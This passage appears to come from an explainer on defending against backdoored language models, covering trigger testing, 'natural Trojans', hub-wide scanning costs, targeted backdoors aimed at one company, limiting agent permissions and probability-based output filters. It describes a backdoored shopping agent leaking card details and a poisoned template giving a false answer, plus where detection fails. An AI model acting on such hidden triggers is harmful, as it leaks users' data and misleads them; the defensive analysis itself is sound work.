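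A reviewer could test each alarm by entering the suspected trigger, but would then have to judge whether the change in behaviour was deliberate. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural Trojans", accidental weaknesses that behave much like planted backdoors. A reviewer of a software package can usually tell whether a behaviour was deliberate by reading the code.

### Testing fewer models and limiting the damage

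A hub could test only its most popular models. Scanning 10,000 models at an hour each would cost about $20,000, leaving money for other tests and for people to review the results. This would protect the largest number of users, but it would miss a backdoored model aimed at one company, since such an attack may need only a few downloads to succeed.

That company can test the model better than a hub can, because it knows which inputs matter to it. Larkfield's programmers would naturally include the company's name in their test prompts, whereas a hub would have no reason to. The programmers could also test the exact version they planned to use, with the same tools and on the same kind of hardware.

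Another option is to limit what a model may do, which can work without anyone detecting the backdoor. An agent that can't run commands can't carry out a hidden instruction to run a script, whatever the trigger is. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful. The shopping agent that leaked card details in the experiment by Fogel and colleagues had to handle those details to complete the purchase. Requiring a person to approve each payment wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the purchase was genuine, but restricting which websites the agent could contact might have.

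Users can also filter a model's outputs. A program that checks generated code for security flaws can catch an unsafe database command whether an attacker planted it or the model made an ordinary mistake. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a more general filter that uses only the probability the model assigns to each token it produces. These probabilities can help detect a backdoor because some triggers make the output unusually predictable. The filter would probably work less well on backdoors that allow many different responses, since their output is harder to predict.

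Fluent wrong answers are the hardest for filters to catch. A filter could have caught the poisoned template's false answer about Nikola Tesla only by checking it against the correct one.
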